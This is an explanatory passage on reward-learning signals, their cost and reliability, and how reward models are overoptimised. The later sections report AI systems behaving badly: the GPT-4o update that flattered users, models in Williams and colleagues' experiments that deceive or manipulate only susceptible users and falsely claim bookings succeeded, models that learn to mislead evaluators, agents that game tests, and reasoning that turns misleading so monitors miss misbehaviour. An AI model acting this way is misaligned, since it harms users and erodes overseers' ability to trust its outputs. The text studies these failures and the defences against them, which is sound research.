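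Demonstrations leave a different ambiguity, which matters when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a step forward on an icy path leaves a robot on grass half of the time and on gravel the other half. A demonstrator's decision to take the step depends only on the step's average reward. If that average is 5, grass could be worth 10 and gravel 0, or the other way round. On a dry path where the step always ends on gravel, it would be worth 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, and no number of demonstrations on the icy path would show which is right. Comparisons of short clips could show which surface is worth more, because one clip can end on grass and the other on gravel.

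Combining two signals reduces the ambiguity only if each resolves something the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of signal leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so collecting the same signal in several environments may help more than collecting several signals in one. These results all assume unlimited data from people who behave as the learner expects, so they don't show which signal is best when data is limited.

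### When the agent misjudges the options

Treating every signal as a choice also adds a source of error, because the agent may be wrong about which options the person had. It knows them for certain only in a comparison and has to guess them for a correction or a demonstration.

Suppose the vacuum's app hides the setting for the bed, and the default is to leave the floor there alone. The owner turns off cleaning for the rug, so the robot receives a plan to clean neither place. If the robot assumes all four plans were available, it will count this as 2 bits and infer that the owner wants both places left alone. But the owner expressed a preference only about the rug, so the robot will be wrong about the bed half the time, and just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

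*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies errors about which options a person was choosing from, and finds that the types have quite different effects on the reward a robot infers. Surprisingly, some types neither help nor harm on average. A designer who is unsure which options people had in mind may therefore be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong. A comparison avoids the problem altogether, an advantage that measuring information in bits does not capture.

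### Six signals in the same experiment

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested several signals under the same conditions. They used ten simulated environments: six walking, running or swimming bodies, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. For each environment and signal, they generated 10,000 labels from the true reward or from already trained expert agents:

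- a rating of a clip of up to 50 steps, from 1 to 10
- a comparison of two clips
- a demonstration by an expert agent
- a correction, in which an expert agent replaces a clip with a better one from the same starting point
- a description, which gives the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- a comparison of two such groups.

A separate reward model was trained on each set of labels, and agents were then trained on its scores, with five repetitions. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, with exceptions such as the swimming task, where demonstrations were best. Other signals matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Some signals produced agents as good as the experts in three environments, but every signal did much worse than the true reward in others, including the swimming task and a four-legged robot.

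Metz and colleagues then added errors to the labels. Reward models trained on descriptions were affected least, while those trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate error sometimes produced better agents, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to clips that were almost equally good.

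A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting agent performed. On the humanoid body, reward models that agreed only weakly with the true reward still produced near-expert agents, while on the four-legged robot, close agreement was associated with poor performance. Developers therefore can't rank signals just by checking how well their reward models predict held-out scores.

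Combining all six signals by averaging the reward models' scores matched the best single signal on a running task, but did no better than the average single signal on a two-legged walking task. Weighting each model by its confidence did not solve the problem. In an earlier, simpler trial on the running task, every pair of signals that excluded corrections did better than either signal alone, so which signals are combined seems to matter more than how many.

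The label counts are equal, but the labels contain very different amounts of information. A comparison carries at most 1 bit, and a rating on a ten-point scale carries at most 3.3 bits. A rating gives one rounded score for a whole clip, while for each description the simulated supervisor gave the exact average true reward of a small group of single steps. The 10,000 clips of 50 steps contain up to 500,000 steps, so the groups average at most about 50 steps each. This difference in information alone could explain much of the advantage of descriptions.

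Corrections were at a disadvantage because the reward model learned from each one only that the expert's clip was better than the original. Jeon and colleagues' method would draw more information from the same label by treating the correction as a choice among every possible change, rather than between two clips.

The labels would also differ greatly in the effort they required if people supplied them. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took four seconds per answer, and at that rate 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours. To give a description, a person would have to picture a group of joint angles and speeds and put a precise value on it, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such labels in practice is difficult. To give a correction, a person would have to steer the simulated body better than the agent did. The ranking is useful for comparing what a learner can do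 with each kind of label once it has them, but it doesn't show which kind to collect because it leaves out this effort.

Human descriptions also worked best in Sumers and colleagues' game, but people were describing a few coloured shapes, which is far easier than describing how a leg moves.

### What a supervisor's time buys

The trade-off Casper and colleagues describe between richness and efficiency comes down to workers' wages and the time each label takes. In *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023) paid online workers $14 an hour to provide both a rich signal and a simple one. For the rich signal, workers wrote 2,023 corrections, such as "brake sooner". For the simple one, they chose the most helpful of three corrections 1,800 times. Because the hourly wage was the same, any difference in cost per label depends on how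 long each label took, which the study does not report.

The corrections were for people learning to draw characters, park a simulated vehicle or perform a movement. Workers saw the learner's attempt next to an expert's, so they could describe the difference without being able to do the task themselves. This lowered the cost of hiring workers, but every task required an expert's attempt.

The quality of the corrections also varied. Srivastava and colleagues used them to train a small network that turns the two attempts into input for an existing, unmodified language model, which then writes a correction. On the parking task, raters preferred these generated corrections to the human ones 60% of the time. The human correction that raters most often passed over was "right hand down, route south". Even a detailed correction tells the learner little if the learner can't work out what it means.

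At $14 an hour, a comparison that takes 4 seconds costs about 1.6 cents. If 10% of such answers are wrong, each carries at most 0.53 bits, so each bit costs at least about 3 cents. A written correction that took 30 seconds would cost about 12 cents and would have to convey about 4 useful bits to match that cost per bit.

Longer attempts change the calculation because the supervisor has to study the work before giving any label. Suppose the 1,000-token sales script takes two minutes to read. Comparing two scripts means reading both, which costs 93 cents and yields at most 1 bit. Finding the first bad step in one script means reading it once and perhaps spending another minute tracing the error, which costs 70 cents and yields up to 4.3 bits, or about 16 cents per bit. The comparison is rough because the two labels give different kinds of information, but it suggests that simple labels suit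 short clips and that richer labels become better value as studying an attempt takes longer relative to giving the label.

Counting labels instead of minutes can mislead, as with the 20-fold saving that Watkins and colleagues claim for advice. A label count also leaves out the time an operator spends watching a robot without correcting it.

### The signals side by side

The table collects figures from the studies described above. Lee and colleagues estimated the prices, $0.67 for human labels and $0.06 for a model's. Because the tasks, years and measures of error differ, the figures give a sense of scale but don't support a ranking. A blank means that these studies give no comparable figure, though one may well exist elsewhere.

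| Signal | What the supervisor must do | Human time | Price | Density | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Write the test once | Almost none per attempt | | 1 per attempt | |
| Live rating | Tell good from bad while watching | About 25 minutes to train a Tetris agent, with practice | | 1 per key press, sometimes spread over several actions | Average rating of the same action ranged from −18.3 to +9.8 |
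| Comparison | Tell which attempt is better | 3–5 seconds for short clips | $0.67 for 304 words of text | 1 per attempt | People disagree on 23–27% of pairs of summaries |
| Step marks | Follow each step | | | Each step up to the first mistake | Up to 25% allowed on an entry test |
| Takeover | Control the robot and watch it throughout | 1–2.5 hours for most HIL-SERL tasks | | Every action under human control | |
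| Written correction | Spot a fault and describe it | | $14 an hour | None until something converts it | |
| Demonstration | Do the task well | | | Every action | |
| User's reaction | Use the agent as usual | None extra | No wage | 1 per suggestion or message | Observers misordered about 40% of pairs when judging from faces |
| AI comparison | Write instructions for the judge | Almost none per label | $0.06 | 1 per attempt | Disagrees with people on 22% of pairs of summaries |
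| Teacher's token scores | Supply a better model or useful feedback | Almost none per label | | Every token | A model given the solution missed 74–87% of flawed attempts when asked to judge them |

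## Whether the signals stay reliable when agents are optimised on them

Most of the error rates in the table above describe how people or models judged fixed behaviour. Training changes behaviour to raise the score, so an agent may learn to write mainly the kind of bad script its reviewer tends to pass.

### Why a higher score can mean worse behaviour

A signal that becomes unreliable when agents are optimised on it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates the effects of random and systematic errors in a reward model.

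Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and the agent picks the answer with the highest score. Some answers come out on top because they are good, and others because the noise favoured them. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain is

true gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variances, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. The score overstates the improvement, but raising it still improves the answers, so this kind of noise can't explain why true quality eventually falls.

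For that to happen, the reward model has to be wrong about unusual answers in particular. Suppose that, among the answers people compared, the longer ones were always better. The reward model may infer that more length is always an improvement, and training then produces answers far longer than any the reward model learned from, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues saw such very long answers in other experiments, and they expect errors like this to be the main cause of the decline.

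### The curve of true score against optimisation

Measuring the decline with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled up to 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

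They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. They measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The true score R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
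- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how quickly true quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

For best-of-n, the distance can be calculated from n because the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows values of the curve for invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

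| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would choose 60,000 answers and get a worse result than with ten.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

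One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the small model's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top answer was one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge". Results for single questions are much noisier than the average.

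Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, while training on 8,000 different comparisons did. A larger agent gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

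### What more labels can buy

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but later work has found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) fits the curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

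Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed, that no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The labels can't identify an answer better than the best of those, and the best of N random draws improves only with the square root of ln N.

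The returns from extra labels therefore diminish quickly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with the logarithm of pM. For best-of-n, this means choosing among a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. Optimising less leaves some of the labels' value unused, while optimising more leads the agent to start exploiting the reward model's errors.

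To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on them. They recorded the highest true score each trained model reached on 128 new requests. The predicted curve fitted well, even when random errors changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the curve's exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers used no human labels and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs testing under ordinary reinforcement learning.

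### Which signals fail sooner

The best evidence on rubrics is the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a weak grader became less reliable as training went on. The evidence on process reward models is weaker, because DeepSeek described its experience with them without publishing scores.

Signals seem to fail soonest when an agent can satisfy them without doing the task, for example by writing extra steps to collect more step scores, or by standing still so that nobody takes over.

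Checks against true answers stayed most reliable in the experiments with AI judges, but a program that checks results can have gaps too. For example, an agent could pass the test for the sales script by finding the file with the expected total and printing that number. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most capable models recommend checking training tasks both by hand and with AI agents, and penalising models that try to exploit the test environment.

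The signals are hard to rank more precisely because the studies optimised agents by different methods and to different degrees. Distance from the starting policy doesn't measure optimisation consistently across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n does for the same rise in score, yet reaches a higher true score before that score declines.

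### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In all these experiments, researchers could compare the learned score with a better one, but a company that trains on its users' approval often has no better score. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic (it told people what they wanted to hear). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

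OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

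For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval is added to the primary signal with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply does, 1.14 to 1.10. The change in weight reverses which reply training favours, though neither signal has become less accurate.

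OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

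The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward. They could show that training had raised users' approval, but not whether approval still meant that the answers were good. OpenAI released the update because users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when measured results look good.

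This account is the company's own early assessment, without published experiments that remove one change at a time. It therefore doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

### Learning to manipulate users

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and trained it further using only approval from simulated users. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the current model's replies, and the researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

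They built four settings in which approval and good behaviour come apart:

- Users of a therapy chatbot want encouragement for a harmful habit.
- A booking assistant runs into an error that the user can't see.
- Users ask whether they should try something harmful for the first time.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in every setting. For example, the booking assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, the model stopped mentioning the dangers of the habit and began encouraging it.

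In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who disapproved of it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and manipulated only those users.

Overall approval would barely reveal a model that manipulates only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they rate honest replies at 0.3 and manipulative ones at 1, while the other users rate them at 0.8 and 0. A model that is honest with everybody averages 0.790, and one that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.804. But in conversations with susceptible users, manipulation more than triples the reward, so training strongly favours it there.

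The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, particularly when users ask for advice about harmful actions. The experiments show that a model can learn to target a small minority of users who reward manipulation, if such a minority exists, but they don't measure how many real users would reward it.

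### Persuading the people who check

Paid evaluators don't have a user's personal stake in an answer, but they can still misjudge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes a model's answers harder for them to judge. The study used widely accepted rewards, whereas earlier work had used rewards designed to be exploitable. Over 150 hours, people judged a model's answers from before and after training, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known correct answers.

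After training, people judged a larger share of wrong answers to be right. This share, the false positive rate, rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. The evaluators had become less reliable because the answers had changed, so an error rate that a developer measured before training would be too low afterwards.

In the two studies, the labels themselves reward the wrong thing, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would mislead the agent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model was right by definition, and the fault lay in the small reward model, which predicted its scores inaccurately.

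### Whether a teacher's scores can be gamed

On-policy distillation appears to avoid the problem because the student's score peaks when it behaves exactly like the teacher, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising with further optimisation. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL used for scoring "unhackable" for this reason, but adds that a low value means the behaviour is desirable only by the teacher's standard.

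That qualification matters when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher treats a Python range as including its end point, so it gives `12` a probability of 0.90 in the sales script and `13` only 0.05. A student that writes the correct `13` with probability 0.60 gets an advantage of ln(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, for that token. Training then makes the student less likely to write `13`, while the KL score improves.

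The student can also inherit faults that came from an earlier reward. If developers trained the teacher on users' approval and it learned to flatter, the student will learn to flatter too, even if no user rates its answers. Distillation prevents the student from finding new ways to exploit the teacher's score, at least once it matches the teacher closely, but it passes on any exploits the teacher has already learned. In self-distillation, a teacher that has access to the solution can also make the student worse on new problems, as the held-out tests showed.

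### Why some developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A grader could score every step of it, which would give the agent a much denser signal than scoring only the final answer. OpenAI recommends against this in guidelines described by The Indian Express, and says that automated graders should not be able to see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning, which developers could then no longer use to detect misbehaviour.

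During parts of the training of several recent models, OpenAI did not keep to the rule against letting graders see a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now measures, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

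### Defences and the evidence for them

Fresh labels are the best-established defence against a reward model that has become outdated. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents showed the cost of collecting all the comparisons at the start. From their curve for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final true score by

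β · d · ln k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to 16. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Collecting new labels can correct a reward model's mistakes about what people will approve of, but it doesn't help when people approve of the wrong behaviour. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, and the model's behaviour still became more extreme as training went on.

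Limiting how far the policy may move from its starting point takes fewer resources. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence, it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the settings. Such a limit prevents the worst of the decline in the true score but doesn't raise its peak, and a developer still needs an independent measure of quality to find that peak.

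Combining several kinds of signal can reduce over-optimisation if the signals fail in different ways. A developer might train three reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that an answer needs a high score from all three. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, though one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that it did not eliminate the problem. Combining models helps less when they share errors, as judges and agents often do. Adding a signal can also do harm by weakening the influence of a better one, as the GPT-4o update shows.

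Williams and colleagues tried two combinations of this kind. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though the agent sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

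Human checks that never feed into the reward can catch what the other defences miss, because the agent is not directly trained to pass them. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o when it did not show up in the automated tests or the A/B tests, and the company made the mistake of overruling them. But one episode is weak evidence of how often such checks succeed, and the increase in false positives shows that careful people can also be misled. They are harder to mislead when they check the agent's work against separate evidence, as when a shopkeeper compares the script's total with the till receipts instead of only reading the script and its comments.

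The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of checker. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, a random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four with those users. A reviewer who found manipulation in all four might record a 2% error rate and consider the model safe to release. Checking 200 conversations with users who seem unusually dependent on the chatbot would show that it manipulates nearly all of them.
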